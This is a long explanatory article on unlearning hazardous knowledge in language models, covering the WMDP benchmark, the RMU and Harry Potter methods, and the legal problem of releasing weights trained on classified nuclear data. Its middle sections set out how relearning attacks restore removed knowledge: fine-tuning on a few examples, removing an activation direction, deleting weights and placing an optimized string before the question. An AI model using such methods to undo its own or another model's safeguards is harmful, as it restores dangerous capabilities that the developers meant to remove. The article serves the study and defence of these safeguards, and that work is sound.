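# Relearning attacks and tamper-resistant unlearning of hazardous knowledge

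## Hazardous knowledge, model weights and the declassification question

Machine unlearning is a family of techniques for removing chosen knowledge from a trained AI model without retraining it from scratch. Researchers first pursued it for privacy, so that a company could honor a request to delete someone's data from a model as well as from a database. Since 2023, a growing share of the work has dealt with dangerous knowledge, such as how to make a virus more transmissible. The main threat to unlearning is the relearning attack, in which someone trains the unlearned model a little further and the supposedly removed knowledge reappears.

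Relearning attacks matter most when the knowledge is secret. Suppose a government laboratory trains a language model on classified documents about nuclear weapons and later wants to give the model to people without security clearances. Even though the documents stay in the laboratory, the model may have retained some of their content, and anyone who receives its weights can train it further on their own computers, unmonitored. The laboratory could first try to make the model forget that content, but it would need to know whether a determined recipient could undo the forgetting.

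The Pentagon has discussed letting AI companies train military versions of their models on classified data, according to a March 2026 report in MIT Technology Review relayed by The Decoder. Until then, the models could process such data but not be trained on it. The talks concern material like surveillance reports and battlefield assessments, not nuclear weapons, but they raise the same problem. Training on a document can leave traces of it in every copy of the model, whereas the operator can wipe a document that was only input to a session.

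### What training changes

A language model is a long calculation that takes in text and gives a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The weights are the numbers in that calculation, several billion of them even in a mid-sized model. Nobody enters facts into them one at a time. A training program feeds the model a batch of text, measures how badly it predicted each next token, and works out for every weight whether a slight increase or a slight decrease would have made the prediction better. Then it moves all the weights a little in the better direction:

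$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \, \nabla L(\theta)$$

Here θ is the list of all the weights, L is the loss (a measure of how bad the predictions are), ∇L is the gradient (the direction in which the loss rises fastest), and η is the learning rate (which sets how far the weights move). Each update is called a training step, and building a large model takes a very large number of them.

Fine-tuning repeats the training procedure on a finished model with a much smaller dataset. The number of steps and the learning rate describe much of what a fine-tuning run does, and an attacker can choose both. The learning rate has to be high enough to change the model but low enough that the model still works. For scale, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, tried learning rates from 0.0001 to 0.005 and runs of 500 to 1,000 steps when they set up an older unlearning method for comparison.

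Fine-tuning every weight of a large model needs expensive hardware. The usual way to avoid that expense is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Edward Hu and colleagues introduced in 2021. Most of a model's weights are stored in large matrices. LoRA freezes each matrix and learns a correction to it, formed by multiplying two much thinner matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, full fine-tuning adjusts about 16.8 million numbers. If the thin matrices have 16 columns and 16 rows respectively, LoRA adjusts about 131,000, under one percent as many. This restricts the changes fine-tuning can make, but it lets someone fine-tune a model with a single good graphics card, so safeguards for public weights have to account for it.

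Most unlearning methods use this same machinery, with two datasets. The forget set holds text whose content the model should lose, and the retain set holds text whose content it should keep. Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of the field, write the usual objective as a sum:

$$L = L_{\text{forget}} + \lambda L_{\text{retain}}$$

In the simplest version, gradient ascent, the first term is the ordinary training loss with its sign flipped, so each step makes the forget-set text less probable. Used alone, this term tends to severely damage the model's general ability. The second term counters this by penalizing any loss of skill on the retain set, and λ sets the balance between the two. Ideally, the result would match a model trained from scratch without the forget set. Because retraining is expensive, unlearning methods try to approximate such a model.

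The choice of forget and retain sets can cause problems. For biology, Li and colleagues built a forget set from the research papers behind their test questions and a retain set from general biology papers. They then found that their method worked better with general Wikipedia text as the retain set, because text too close to the forget set brought back the unlearned knowledge. But with the Wikipedia text, the model also lost much of its knowledge of introductory virology.

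### Hidden or removed, elicited or taught

When a model stops giving dangerous answers after unlearning, the knowledge may be gone from its weights, so that no manipulation of them could bring it out. Or the knowledge may still be there, with the model merely steered away from showing it. For example, a model trained to reply "I don't know" to questions about anthrax may still have everything it learned about anthrax. The two states can look identical in ordinary conversation.

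Ren and colleagues sort methods by which of these outcomes their designers intended, and they warn that many methods meant for removal may in practice only suppress. They also suggest that privacy law may demand real removal while filtering harmful knowledge may need only suppression. That seems right for a model that stays on its owner's servers, where users see nothing but the output. It does not carry over to weights in a stranger's hands, because the stranger can change whatever does the suppressing. (Researchers gave removal a formal, testable definition in October 2024.)

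Relearning attacks are the natural way to look for hidden knowledge, but their results are easy to misread. Suppose an unlearned model fails a biology test, then passes after an attacker fine-tunes it on virology papers. The model may have learned the answers for the first time from the papers, in which case the result is no evidence against the unlearning. Or the papers may not have contained the answers, and the training only restored the model's access to facts still stored in its weights, which means the unlearning failed. To distinguish these cases, a tester has to control what the fine-tuning text contains, or run the same fine-tuning on a model that never had the knowledge and compare the results.

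Whether releasing a model's weights leaks classified information depends on what the recipient already has. A recipient who holds the classified documents can train any model on them, so the laboratory's weights add no danger. The concern is a recipient who has only unclassified physics and engineering texts and fine-tunes the model on them to try to recover the classified content. Experiments in which the attacker fine-tunes on the forget set therefore test a stronger attacker than most recipients of declassified weights would be, and a defense that fails them might still work against someone with only unclassified texts.

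### The WMDP questions

Most of the evidence on hazardous knowledge comes from one test, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, or WMDP. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI led the consortium of academics and technical consultants that built it, at a cost of more than $200,000. It has 3,668 four-option multiple-choice questions: 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. The Center for AI Safety's announcement, *The WMDP Benchmark*, lists 4,157 questions in the first release, so the earliest published scores are not exactly comparable with later ones. The test has since become standard and has an entry in the UK government's public evaluation library, Inspect Evals' *WMDP*.

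The questions are proxies because publishing dangerous questions would spread the danger. Li and colleagues aimed for knowledge just short of hazardous, including precursors such as published research on making pathogens more transmissible, neighbors such as chemistry close to the boundary of what is sensitive, and components such as one working part of a cyberweapon. At least two experts from different organizations checked every question. The team removed any question that an expert flagged as sensitive, and outside lawyers assessed the rest against US export-control rules.

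Li and colleagues could test whether scores on the proxy questions reflect knowledge that is actually hazardous, because they had withheld 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish. Zephyr-7B, an open model with about seven billion weights, scored about the same on the private questions as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning. This is encouraging, but the test covered only one model and one subject, and with 122 questions, chance alone can shift a score by eight or nine percentage points either way.

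A model that guesses at random gets 25 percent, so the useful range of the test starts there. Zephyr-7B scored 63.7 percent on the biology questions before unlearning. If a model either knows an answer or guesses blindly, that score means it knew about 52 percent of the answers and guessed the others. On 1,273 questions, pure guessing should land within about two and a half points of 25 percent nearly every time, so an unlearned model that scores 31 percent still shows some knowledge. A score far below 25 percent would also be suspicious, since a model can consistently avoid the right answers only if something in it distinguishes them from the wrong ones.

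The scoring program counts whichever of the four letters the model rates most probable as its answer, so a model cannot lower its score by refusing to answer. Li and colleagues conclude that a model with a low score likely lacks the knowledge needed to help with malicious use. That inference is fair for an ordinary model but much weaker for an unlearned model, which has been deliberately trained to do badly on this material. Li and colleagues are more careful about high scores, noting that a high score does not make a model dangerous, because the model may have memorized facts without being able to combine them into a working plan.

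WMDP has no nuclear questions. Li and colleagues begin from a White House order that names chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber weapons, but they cover only three of the five and do not explain why they leave out the other two. The closest they come is a side experiment in unlearning high-school and college physics. A likely reason is that outsiders could not have written good nuclear questions, or published them if they had. When Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wanted to test them for nuclear risk, it had to work with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the US agency responsible for the nuclear stockpile. Agency staff probed the models in a secure environment for a year, then gave the company a list of warning signs written at a classification level that allowed them to share it. The company built its own test prompts from examples the agency supplied,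 and the agency checked the results.

So the public evidence comes from a different sort of knowledge. *ICCU* (2026), a paper on a newer unlearning method, points out that the knowledge WMDP tests overlaps heavily with the text on which developers train ordinary models. Researchers can therefore test unlearning on any existing model, but they have no full list of the documents from which it learned biology, so their forget set is a sample. A laboratory that had added classified documents in a separate, recorded training run would have such a list for the material it wanted the model to forget. In that one respect, its task might be easier than the one in the published experiments.

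### What the law tests

In US law, information about the design, manufacture and use of nuclear weapons is called Restricted Data. Section 142 of the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, now in Title 42 of the U.S. Code, directs the Atomic Energy Commission to determine from time to time which Restricted Data can be published "without undue risk to the common defense and security", and to declassify those data. The Department of Energy has since inherited this work. Under a separate subsection, the Commission and the Department of Defense must jointly decide whether publishing data that relate mainly to the military use of atomic weapons would be an "unreasonable risk". If they disagree, the President decides. A model trained on an archive that mixes the two kinds of data could contain both.

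Congress introduced the word "undue" in 1954. The original Act of 1946 required that data be publishable "without adversely affecting the common defense and security", according to a table on the Federation of American Scientists website that compares the two wordings. Read literally, the 1946 test rules out any harm, while the 1954 test accepts some risk and leaves the amount to judgment.

Both tests apply to information, but a file of weights is an object that may or may not contain that information. People can easily miss this difference when they talk about "declassifying a model". The U.S. Department of Energy's *Restricted Data Declassification Decisions 1946 to the Present* (2001) is a history of decisions about facts and subjects. Once the government declassifies a fact, that fact is unclassified wherever it appears. A document, however, has to be checked for secrets it may still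 contain. A provision in the National Archives' *Atomic Energy Defense Provisions* requires a plan to prevent the accidental release of "records containing Restricted Data" when old files are automatically declassified, because the secrets in those records stay classified.

Weights trained on weapons data raise the second issue. The laboratory would have to claim that its file no longer contains the data, since nobody proposes to publish them, and unlearning would be pointless if the government decided they were safe to publish. Knowledge hidden in the weights would defeat that claim just as knowledge in plain view would. One could instead argue that a secret still in the weights poses no undue risk if extracting it takes enormous effort. This claim is weaker and perhaps easier to support, but it applies a test about publishing data to a file that still contains the data and only makes them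 hard to extract. The technical evidence affects the two claims differently.

### Why a release is final

A company that keeps a model on its own servers can monitor how people use it, block new attacks, or withdraw the model. Li and colleagues exclude fine-tuning after unlearning from their threat model because such a provider can always let customers fine-tune first, then apply unlearning just before the model goes into service. They acknowledge that their work does not address relearning in models whose weights are public.

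A developer loses all of those options once it publishes the weights. Seven billion weights, stored at the common two bytes each, take up 14 gigabytes and fit on a cheap memory stick. Every copy is exact and runs without any contact with the developer. The developer can delete the original download and issue a corrected version, but the old copies keep working, and nobody can count them. The safeguard in those copies stays fixed while attacks keep improving. An extraction method that someone invents five years later will work on the unchanged file, so testing before release has to account for attacks that do not exist yet.

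Under 2013 amendments to the Atomic Energy Act, officials may return certain nuclear weapons design information to the Restricted Data category after removing it. This applies only to information that stayed protected as defense information in the meantime. The Act's subsections on publication contain no similar provision.

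## How unlearned knowledge came back after light fine-tuning, 2023 to 2024

Between October 2023 and March 2024, two teams published unlearning methods that seemed to work on large language models. By the end of September 2024, other researchers had largely reversed the effects of both, in one case by fine-tuning on ten examples. The models in these experiments are small and old by now, so the percentages are only of historical interest, but researchers still commonly use the methods for comparison. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (August 2026) tests the later of the two, RMU, alongside four other methods.

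### Gradient ascent

In 2022, Joel Jang and colleagues used gradient ascent, which is training with the sign of the loss flipped, to make language models forget private text. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction* (2026) still includes gradient ascent among its representative methods.

At each position in a forget-set passage, the training program takes the probability p that the model gave to the token that really comes next, and adjusts the weights to make p smaller. The loss at that position is −log p, which is near zero when the model predicts well and grows as it predicts worse. Before a model produces probabilities, it gives every candidate token a raw score, called a logit. For the logit z of the true next token, the gradient is

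$$\frac{\partial(-\log p)}{\partial z} = -(1-p)$$

Gradient ascent pushes on a token's logit with size 0.01 when the model gives the token a 99 percent probability, and with size 0.99 when that probability has fallen to 1 percent. It therefore starts slowest on the tokens the model predicts with the highest probability and pushes hardest on those it has already stopped predicting. It also has no natural stopping point, because −log p grows without limit as p approaches zero. This is one reason it does so much damage when a developer uses it alone.

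Eldan and Russinovich (2023), in *Who's Harry Potter?*, considered using gradient ascent to make a model forget the Harry Potter novels but got poor results. They give the example of a line in which Harry walks up to someone and says "Hello. My name is". If the next word in the book is "Harry", training the model against predicting it mostly damages the model's understanding of the phrase "my name is". A model predicts most words in a novel from its knowledge of English, with little help from the plot. Names also have close substitutes. When asked for Harry's two best friends, the original model puts nearly all its probability on "Ron" or "Hermione". Many steps of gradient ascent would eventually make "Ron" less likely, but the model would then switch to "Hermione".

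### Who's Harry Potter

Eldan and Russinovich, both at Microsoft, trained their model to predict, for every token in the Harry Potter books, what a model never trained on the books would have predicted. They called this the generic prediction. They had no such model, so they estimated its predictions in two ways and combined the estimates.

The first way begins, oddly, by teaching the model more about Harry Potter. They trained a copy of it further on the books, which made the copy inclined to steer any text toward Hogwarts. Tokens whose logits rose during this extra training are probably specific to the books, so the method marks them down:

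$$v_{\text{generic}} = v_{\text{baseline}} - \alpha \, \text{ReLU}(v_{\text{reinforced}} - v_{\text{baseline}})$$

Each v is a list of logits, one for every possible next token, from either the original model (baseline) or the copy with extra training (reinforced). ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so the formula lowers only the logits that rose with the extra training. α, which was set to 5, controls how much it lowers them.

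This method failed when the original model already gave a name such a high probability that extra training barely changed its logit. In those cases, the researchers asked GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, to list expressions peculiar to the books and suggest generic replacements. The resulting dictionary had about 1,500 entries, including "Mystic Academy" for Hogwarts and "Skyball" for Quidditch. A program put the replacements into each passage, ran the original model on the altered text, and recorded the model's predictions. These predictions replaced the baseline in the formula above.

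The last step was to fine-tune the original model on the unaltered text, with the generic predictions as targets. Because the real names stay in the input, the model learns to continue "Harry Potter studies" as it would for an unknown schoolboy. Eldan and Russinovich describe the goal as breaking the link between Harry Potter and magic, since renaming Harry would have left the story intact under another name. The fine-tuning took about 150 steps and one GPU-hour, compared with the more than 184,000 GPU-hours Meta used to train the model, the seven-billion-weight version of Llama 2.

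They measured success with 300 prompts designed to elicit knowledge of the books. GPT-4 graded the completions, giving full credit for an unmistakable detail and a fifth of that for a typical theme such as wizards. The average score fell from 0.290 to 0.007, the equivalent of about two unmistakable details in 300 completions. Scores on general tests fell by only a point or two in most cases. However, the original model knew the books thoroughly and still scored only 0.290, so the prompts often failed to draw out knowledge it had.

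Eldan and Russinovich acknowledged that their tests were limited. They reported some leaks, including "Hogwarts" in a list of fictional schools, and warned that more adversarial methods might find more. They also doubted that the technique would carry over to nonfiction, which has fewer distinctive names and more ideas. They published the model and invited others to attack it. They expected the method to erase some neighboring knowledge as well, and assumed a developer could easily restore it by fine-tuning on related text. An attacker could try to restore the targeted knowledge the same way.

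### RMU

Li and colleagues, who built the WMDP questions, needed to unlearn whole fields such as virology, for which a dictionary of names is little help. Their method works on a model's activations. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, and each layer turns the list of numbers it receives into a new list for the next. These lists are the activations, and they hold the information the model has computed about the text so far.

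The method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), picks one layer and keeps a frozen copy of the original model for reference. It then trains the weights to make this sum small:

$$L = \mathbb{E}\,\| M_\theta(x_f) - c\,u \|^2 + \lambda \, \mathbb{E}\,\| M_\theta(x_r) - M_0(x_r) \|^2$$

x_f is text from the forget set and x_r is text from the retain set. M_θ(x) is the activations at the chosen layer of the model being trained, and M_0(x) is those of the frozen copy. The vector u is random and fixed, c sets its length, and 𝔼 is an average over the texts. The first term pushes the activations for all hazardous text toward one meaningless point, so the later layers receive noise and the model typically produces gibberish. The second term keeps the activations for harmless text near their original values, and λ sets the balance between the two terms, as before.

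RMU changes weights in only three neighboring layers, so it took little enough compute to use on a model with 34 billion weights. The first release of the method was called CUT and used a meaningful direction instead of a random one. Li and colleagues computed this direction by subtracting the activations for a prompt like "You are an expert at bioterrorism" from those for "You are a novice at bioterrorism", hoping to push the model toward a beginner's level of knowledge.

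CUT lowered the biology score of Zephyr-7B from 65.5 to 29.3 percent and its cybersecurity score from 42.9 to 24.9 percent, the level of guessing. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge in 57 subjects, fell only from 58.5 to 57.0 percent. The best of three older methods left the biology score at 45.2 percent and lowered the MMLU score more. RMU performed much like CUT. Łucki, Wei and colleagues tested Li and colleagues' published RMU version of Zephyr-7B in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024). It scored 29.9 percent on biology and 57.1 percent on MMLU, compared with 64.4 and 58.1 percent for the original model.

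Li and colleagues also checked for knowledge that the model's answers might not reveal. They trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict the right answer from a model's activations, and the probes did barely better than chance at every layer. They then ran GCG, an automated search for a string of text that makes a model answer a question it would otherwise refuse. On the original 34-billion-weight model, GCG succeeded within 50 steps. On the unlearned model, it had produced only gibberish after 2,500 steps and more than seven hours. They tried GCG on only one biology question and one cybersecurity question.

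Li and colleagues, who introduced RMU, draw different conclusions in different versions of their paper about whether it removes knowledge. They argue from the probe results that RMU does more than hide information superficially. Elsewhere they note that they changed only three layers, and concede that "RMU perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it". They therefore fine-tuned the unlearned model on the whole forget set, and the hazardous capabilities came back, as Łucki and colleagues report. They had already acknowledged this gap for models with public weights, and they asked others to work on it.

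### The first outside tests

Researchers first took up the invitation to attack the Harry Potter model in early 2024. *The Boy Who Survived* (2024) stated in its subtitle that removing Harry Potter "is harder than reported". Lynch, Guo and colleagues tested the model more systematically in *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*, published in February 2024. When they repeated the familiarity test with a newer version of GPT-4 as grader, the unlearned model scored 77 percent below the original, compared with a drop of about 98 percent in Eldan and Russinovich's own figures. The unlearned model was also less familiar with the books than the original when prompted in Spanish or Russian, so the unlearning was not confined to English. Two prompts of the kind used to bypass a chatbot's safeguards raised its familiarity only modestly.

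Fine-tuning restored more of the knowledge. Lynch and colleagues trained both the unlearned model and the original on 800 or 8,000 sentences from the first three Harry Potter books, about 1 or 10 percent of the series. After 8,000 sentences, the unlearned model was almost as familiar with Harry Potter as the original had been before any extra training. It was still less familiar than the original model trained on the same excerpts, so the unlearning still had some effect.

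They also suspected that the familiarity test overstated how well the unlearning had worked. A model scores well on that test by writing words specific to the Harry Potter world, which the unlearning had trained it to avoid. So they had GPT-4 write 1,239 trivia questions. Most of the gap between the unlearned model and the original disappeared when the models only had to choose between two answers. When they had to write short answers, the unlearned model did slightly better than the original. Linear probes recovered the answers to easy questions equally well from both models.

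Later researchers pointed out that the excerpts used for fine-tuning could have taught the model some of the answers, such as who Harry's friends are. The trivia results do not have this problem, because Lynch and colleagues obtained them without fine-tuning, but they concern a model whose makers had only tried to change how it continues a story. A cleaner test of relearning needed fine-tuning text that did not contain the answers.

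### Bringing back a name the text never contained

In June 2024, Hu, Fu and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University published experiments on relearning attacks in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*. They assume an attacker who can fine-tune the unlearned model, either because its weights are public or because a company sells fine-tuning as a service. The attacker doesn't have the original model or the full forget set, but does have some related text that does not answer the questions of interest. This text might be a harmless part of the forget set or public material on the same subject.

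The clearest example uses Harry Potter. Hu and colleagues first trained Llama 2 on the novels, on questions and answers about them, and on fan discussions, to ensure it knew the material. Then they applied Eldan and Russinovich's unlearning method. When asked which character campaigns for the rights of house-elves at Hogwarts, the model now answered "Emily". For the attack, they took one of the books and deleted every sentence containing "Hermione" or "Granger". They fine-tuned the unlearned model on the remaining text, which still had plenty about Harry, Ron and their teachers. After 400 steps, the model answered the house-elf question with "Hermione Granger".

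The model could not have copied the name from the text. Most likely, unlearning made the name improbable but left its associations with the other characters in place, so when fine-tuning made Harry, Ron and Hogwarts probable again, the name came back too. In a variant, Hu and colleagues deleted only the first names "Hermione" and "Ron" and left the surnames. The model restored both first names and matched them correctly to Granger and Weasley. More training did not always help the attacker. After 1,600 steps, the model answered the house-elf question with "Dolores Umbridge", another character in the series.

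Across ten questions whose answer is Hermione Granger, the attack succeeded more than 70 percent of the time when the unlearning had been light. It succeeded less often the longer Hu and colleagues had run the unlearning, but longer unlearning also tends to do more harm to the rest of the model.

Hermione Granger is so famous that her name must have appeared many times in Llama 2's original training data. For a stricter test, Hu and colleagues used TOFU, which Pratyush Maini and colleagues had created for unlearning research. It consists of questions and answers about fictional authors, so a model can learn about their books only by being trained on TOFU. Hu and colleagues trained Phi-1.5, a small Microsoft model, on the full set, then used gradient ascent to unlearn 200 question-and-answer pairs about ten of the authors.

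One of these authors, Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, supposedly wrote *Promise by the Seine* and *Le Petit Sultan*. The relearning text mentioned only the first book, and the attacker wanted the title of the second. The unlearned model answered "Tensor Law". After 15 relearning steps it gave a different wrong title, after 30 it gave "Le Petit Sultan", and after 48 it gave "Promise by the River Algiers", a garbled version of the title in the relearning text. Here too, the success rate exceeded 70 percent after light unlearning and declined for every version of the model after 40 relearning steps. Near misses counted as failures, such as "The Whispering Heart" for another author's *The Whisper of Hearts*.

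Hu and colleagues then gave the same relearning text to an ordinary Phi-1.5 that had never seen the invented authors. It produced none of the missing titles after 30, 48 or 60 steps. A model that had learned and then unlearned the titles recovered them 40, 30 and 20 percent of the time at the same three points. With only ten authors these percentages are rough, but the gap between zero and 40 percent is large. The titles must have come from the unlearned model's weights, because they were not in the relearning text.

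The third benchmark was WMDP. Hu and colleagues chose 15 questions whose answers the model had unlearned, found public articles on the same topics, and had a GPT model use them to write paragraphs of general background that left out the answers. They then tested the model on 70 questions without the multiple-choice options, and GPT-4 graded its written answers from 1 to 10. In the example they describe, the average score was 1.27 after unlearning with gradient ascent and rose to 6.2 after one pass through the relearning text. When they used LoRA for the unlearning, Zephyr-7B's score fell from 5.92 to 1.67, and relearning raised it to 5.2. Two other unlearning methods, one of them negative preference optimization (NPO), resisted relearning no better.

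These WMDP grades are weaker evidence than the invented book titles because a high grade means only that GPT-4 rated an answer relevant, and a fluent, relevant answer about viruses can still be wrong. After relearning, a model unlearned with RMU could easily pick correct options on multiple-choice questions, but Hu and colleagues could not get it to complete sentences properly. The attack on RMU worked much better when the attacker knew which layer RMU had altered, but it also worked without that knowledge.

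In another experiment, Hu and colleagues examined when an unlearned fact is likely to return. They had Llama 2 memorize lists of first names containing the pair "Anthony Mark", then unlearned the lists until the model never produced the pair. They then retrained the model on the same lists, each cut off at "Anthony". When the pair had originally appeared seven times, the model produced "Mark" in 8 percent of trials after 7 relearning steps, 48 percent after 12 and 100 percent after 17. After 17 steps, the rate was 23 percent when the pair had appeared three times and zero when it had appeared once.

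So the attack depended on how strongly the original training had linked the missing item to something the attacker could supply. In a classified archive, a figure that appears beside the same unclassified term in hundreds of reports might be easier to recover than one that appears in a single memo, though nobody has shown that this pattern holds outside lists of names. The kind of text also mattered. English text that ended in "Anthony" brought the pair back every time, while a list of women's names did so in 20 percent of trials and gibberish in 9 percent.

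### Ten examples against RMU

In September 2024, Łucki and colleagues at ETH Zurich and Princeton found that text only loosely connected to the missing knowledge was very effective at recovering it from a model unlearned with RMU, although these earlier results suggested it would work poorly. They attacked the published RMU version of Zephyr-7B and tested it on all the WMDP biology questions. For comparison, they made two more versions of Zephyr-7B. They trained one with NPO, a modified gradient ascent that weakens as the unwanted text becomes improbable, which spares the model some of the usual damage. They trained the other with direct preference optimization (DPO), a common way to train models to refuse dangerous requests, without any unlearning.

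They fine-tuned each model on between 5 and 1,000 examples. Depending on the run, the examples came from the forget set, Wikipedia text, or the WMDP retain set, which contains no forget-set documents. Fine-tuning on ten retain-set examples raised the RMU model's accuracy from 29.9 to 61.6 percent, compared with 64.4 percent for the original model. This restored about nine-tenths of the lost accuracy and lowered the MMLU score by less than two points. With 1,000 retain-set examples, all three models recovered completely.

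| Biology score on WMDP, in percent (original model: 64.4) | RMU | NPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any attack | 29.9 | 29.5 | 27.9 |
| Fine-tuning on 10 retain-set examples | 61.6 | 52.7 | 57.0 |
| Fine-tuning on 5 forget-set examples | 62.4 | 47.4 | 57.3 |
| Removing one direction per layer from the activations | 64.7 | 45.1 | 50.7 |
| Deleting a small share of the weights | 54.0 | 40.4 | 50.4 |
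| Adding an optimized string before the question | 53.9 | 46.0 | 49.0 |

RMU had been the leading method for unlearning hazardous knowledge, but every attack in the table defeated it more completely than plain refusal training. Łucki and colleagues concluded that unlearning mostly obscures knowledge, much as refusal training does. *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (November 2024) likewise found that retraining on harmless data restored the hazardous capabilities of models unlearned with RMU and an older method, LLMU. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, a July 2026 survey, still describes the work of Łucki and colleagues as the most comprehensive adversarial test of the leading unlearning methods.

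Łucki and colleagues also explained why GCG had failed against RMU in the original tests. GCG searches for a string to put after the question, but by then the model has already processed the hazardous words and its activations are full of noise. Łucki and colleagues put the string before the question, where it could keep the model from detecting the topic. They tuned it on six questions, and it worked across the whole test. Li and colleagues had therefore measured RMU's resistance to one particular search, and a small redesign by people who knew how RMU works defeated it.

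NPO held up better, and Łucki and colleagues saw some signs that it unlearned more deeply. It also harmed the model more, lowering its MMLU score from 58.1 percent to 52.1. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) compared the two families of methods more broadly. Methods like NPO generally resisted relearning on the unlearned subject better, while methods that scramble activations resisted fine-tuning on other subjects better, but an attacker with the weights can try both kinds of fine-tuning.

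### Could the attacker's text have taught the answers?

The ten retain-set examples, drawn from biology papers outside the forget set, contain far too little text to have taught the RMU model the answers it regained, even though such papers do teach some biology. The rise from 29.9 to 61.6 percent means about 400 more correct answers, so each example would have to supply some 40, on topics from viral genetics to the history of biological weapons. The five forget-set examples do come from the right field, but they brought back slightly more than 400 answers, so each would have to supply over 80.

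Three of the attacks in the table avoid the objection more directly because they involve no fine-tuning. Łucki and colleagues ran hazardous text through the original model and the unlearned one, and averaged the difference between their activations at each layer. They then removed the component along that average difference from the unlearned model's activations while it answered questions. The weights did not change, and the RMU model scored 64.7 percent, as high as before unlearning. The original model knows the answers and was used to find these directions, but a single average direction per layer has no room for answers to hundreds of separate questions. Łucki and colleagues also devised a version that does not need the original model.

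The recovery after deleting weights is the hardest result to explain as the model being taught new knowledge. The researchers set to zero the weights that mattered on hazardous text but contributed little to general ability. These were 0.9 percent of the weights in the RMU model, and deleting them raised its biology score to 54.0 percent. Deleting weights cannot teach a model virology, so the deleted weights must have been suppressing knowledge stored elsewhere in the model.

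Some attacks only partly restored the model's abilities. With the optimized string in front of the question, the RMU model could hold a conversation again, but its written answers were often wrong and overconfident even when its multiple-choice score was high. Hu and colleagues found the same gap between multiple-choice and written answers. This gap offers some reassurance to an operator worried about amateurs asking for instructions, but little to a laboratory that must determine whether hazardous knowledge is still in the weights, since a model that reliably picks the right option out of four still contains information about the answer.

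One smaller problem with the fine-tuning results is that a model that relearns some biology might deduce other answers from it, without having stored them. Hu and colleagues ruled this out for invented book titles, which cannot be deduced from one another, but many facts in real virology follow from others. In October 2024, *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* introduced a test built on independent facts to address this problem.

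## A test of whether facts are removed or only hidden, October 2024

Aghyad Deeb, of Harvard University, and Fabien Roger, who did the work at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, wanted a test in which the model could not have learned the answers from the attacker's text. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, they defined removal mathematically, then tested for it with facts that cannot be inferred from one another.

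### A definition of removal

The paper's example is the founding of the World Health Organization in 1948. Imagine a second world that is identical except that the founding took place in 1949 and every document gives that date. Someone trains a model in each world, then uses the same procedure to make both forget the date. If the procedure removes the date, a person given one of the two sets of weights can't tell which world it came from. The weights may still differ, because training involves chance, but the differences must not depend on the year.

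Let Y be the right answer (1948 or 1949), θ the weights after the original training, and U(θ) the weights after unlearning. The procedure has fully removed the information if and only if

$$I(U(\theta);\, Y) = 0$$

I stands for mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. If the two years are equally likely at the start, the uncertainty about Y is one bit. Someone who could name the right year from the weights 90 percent of the time would prove that the weights hold at least half a bit of information about it. If someone did no better than a coin toss, a better method might still succeed.

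Under this definition, whether a fact is present does not depend on the model's answers or on the effort needed to extract it. If unlearning made a model answer "1949" whenever the truth was 1948, and "1948" whenever it was 1949, the model would get all of these questions wrong, but anyone who knew the rule could work out the true year from its answers. A date that takes a year of computing to extract also counts as present. A laboratory that claims its model's weights no longer contain any secret data is claiming removal in this strict sense.

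The definition applies only to answers that nobody could guess. Anyone who knows roughly what the World Health Organization is can rule out that it was founded in the Middle Ages, but general knowledge does not help much in choosing between 1948 and 1949.

### Retraining on T

Nobody can calculate this mutual information for a real language model, because that would require training many copies in many imaginary worlds. Deeb and Roger estimate it with an attack. A tester collects independent facts that the model knows, meaning that no fact can be worked out from the others and the rest of the training data combined. The tester splits the facts at random into two groups, T and V, and the developer unlearns both. The attacker then receives the unlearned weights and the facts in T, and tries to recover the facts in V.

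The attack, retraining on T, consists of fine-tuning the unlearned model on T and then testing it on V. The facts in T can't teach the model the facts in V. But if unlearning gave the model a general tendency to suppress such facts, training it to answer questions from T should weaken that tendency for V as well. If the facts in V are gone, the model will answer V's questions no better than by guessing.

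Earlier researchers had often measured how quickly an unlearned model relearned the forget set. Interpreting that speed requires comparison with a model that never had the knowledge, and building one means repeating pretraining, the long first stage of training on an enormous collection of text. Using independent facts removes the need for this comparison. Deeb and Roger also considered linear probes inadequate, because probes read a model's activations and can miss information in its weights, as probes had with RMU.

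They write the developer's goal as a contest:

$$U^* = \arg\min_{U} \; \max_{\text{Attack}} \; \mathbb{E}\left[\text{Accuracy}_V\big(\text{Attack}_T(U_{T \cup V}(\theta))\big)\right]$$

The attacker picks whichever attack gives the highest accuracy on V, the developer picks the unlearning method that keeps this accuracy lowest, and 𝔼 averages over random ways of splitting the facts. High accuracy on V after retraining on T shows that the information was still in the weights. Because retraining is only one of the available attacks, low accuracy shows only that this attack did not recover the information.

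### The facts and the methods

Deeb and Roger ran most of their experiments on the eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, an open model from Meta. They built four datasets and divided each into five parts of 157 facts. They used four parts (628 facts) as T and the fifth as V.

The Years dataset contains questions about when 20th-century events happened, such as Juan Carlos I becoming King of Spain in 1975, with nearby years as the wrong options. The subjects in MMLU, the general-knowledge test, were grouped into ten broad categories so that T and V never shared one. Four categories went to T, one to V and five to the retain set.

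WMDP needed the most work because many of its questions overlap. For example, two are about the same program in the 2014 Jeep Cherokee. Deeb and Roger left out the chemistry questions, deleted those that test a skill, and used an automatic filter to remove questions with similar wording. This left 785 of the 3,260 biology and cybersecurity questions. They deliberately made the filter aggressive, and most of the questions it removed were not true duplicates.

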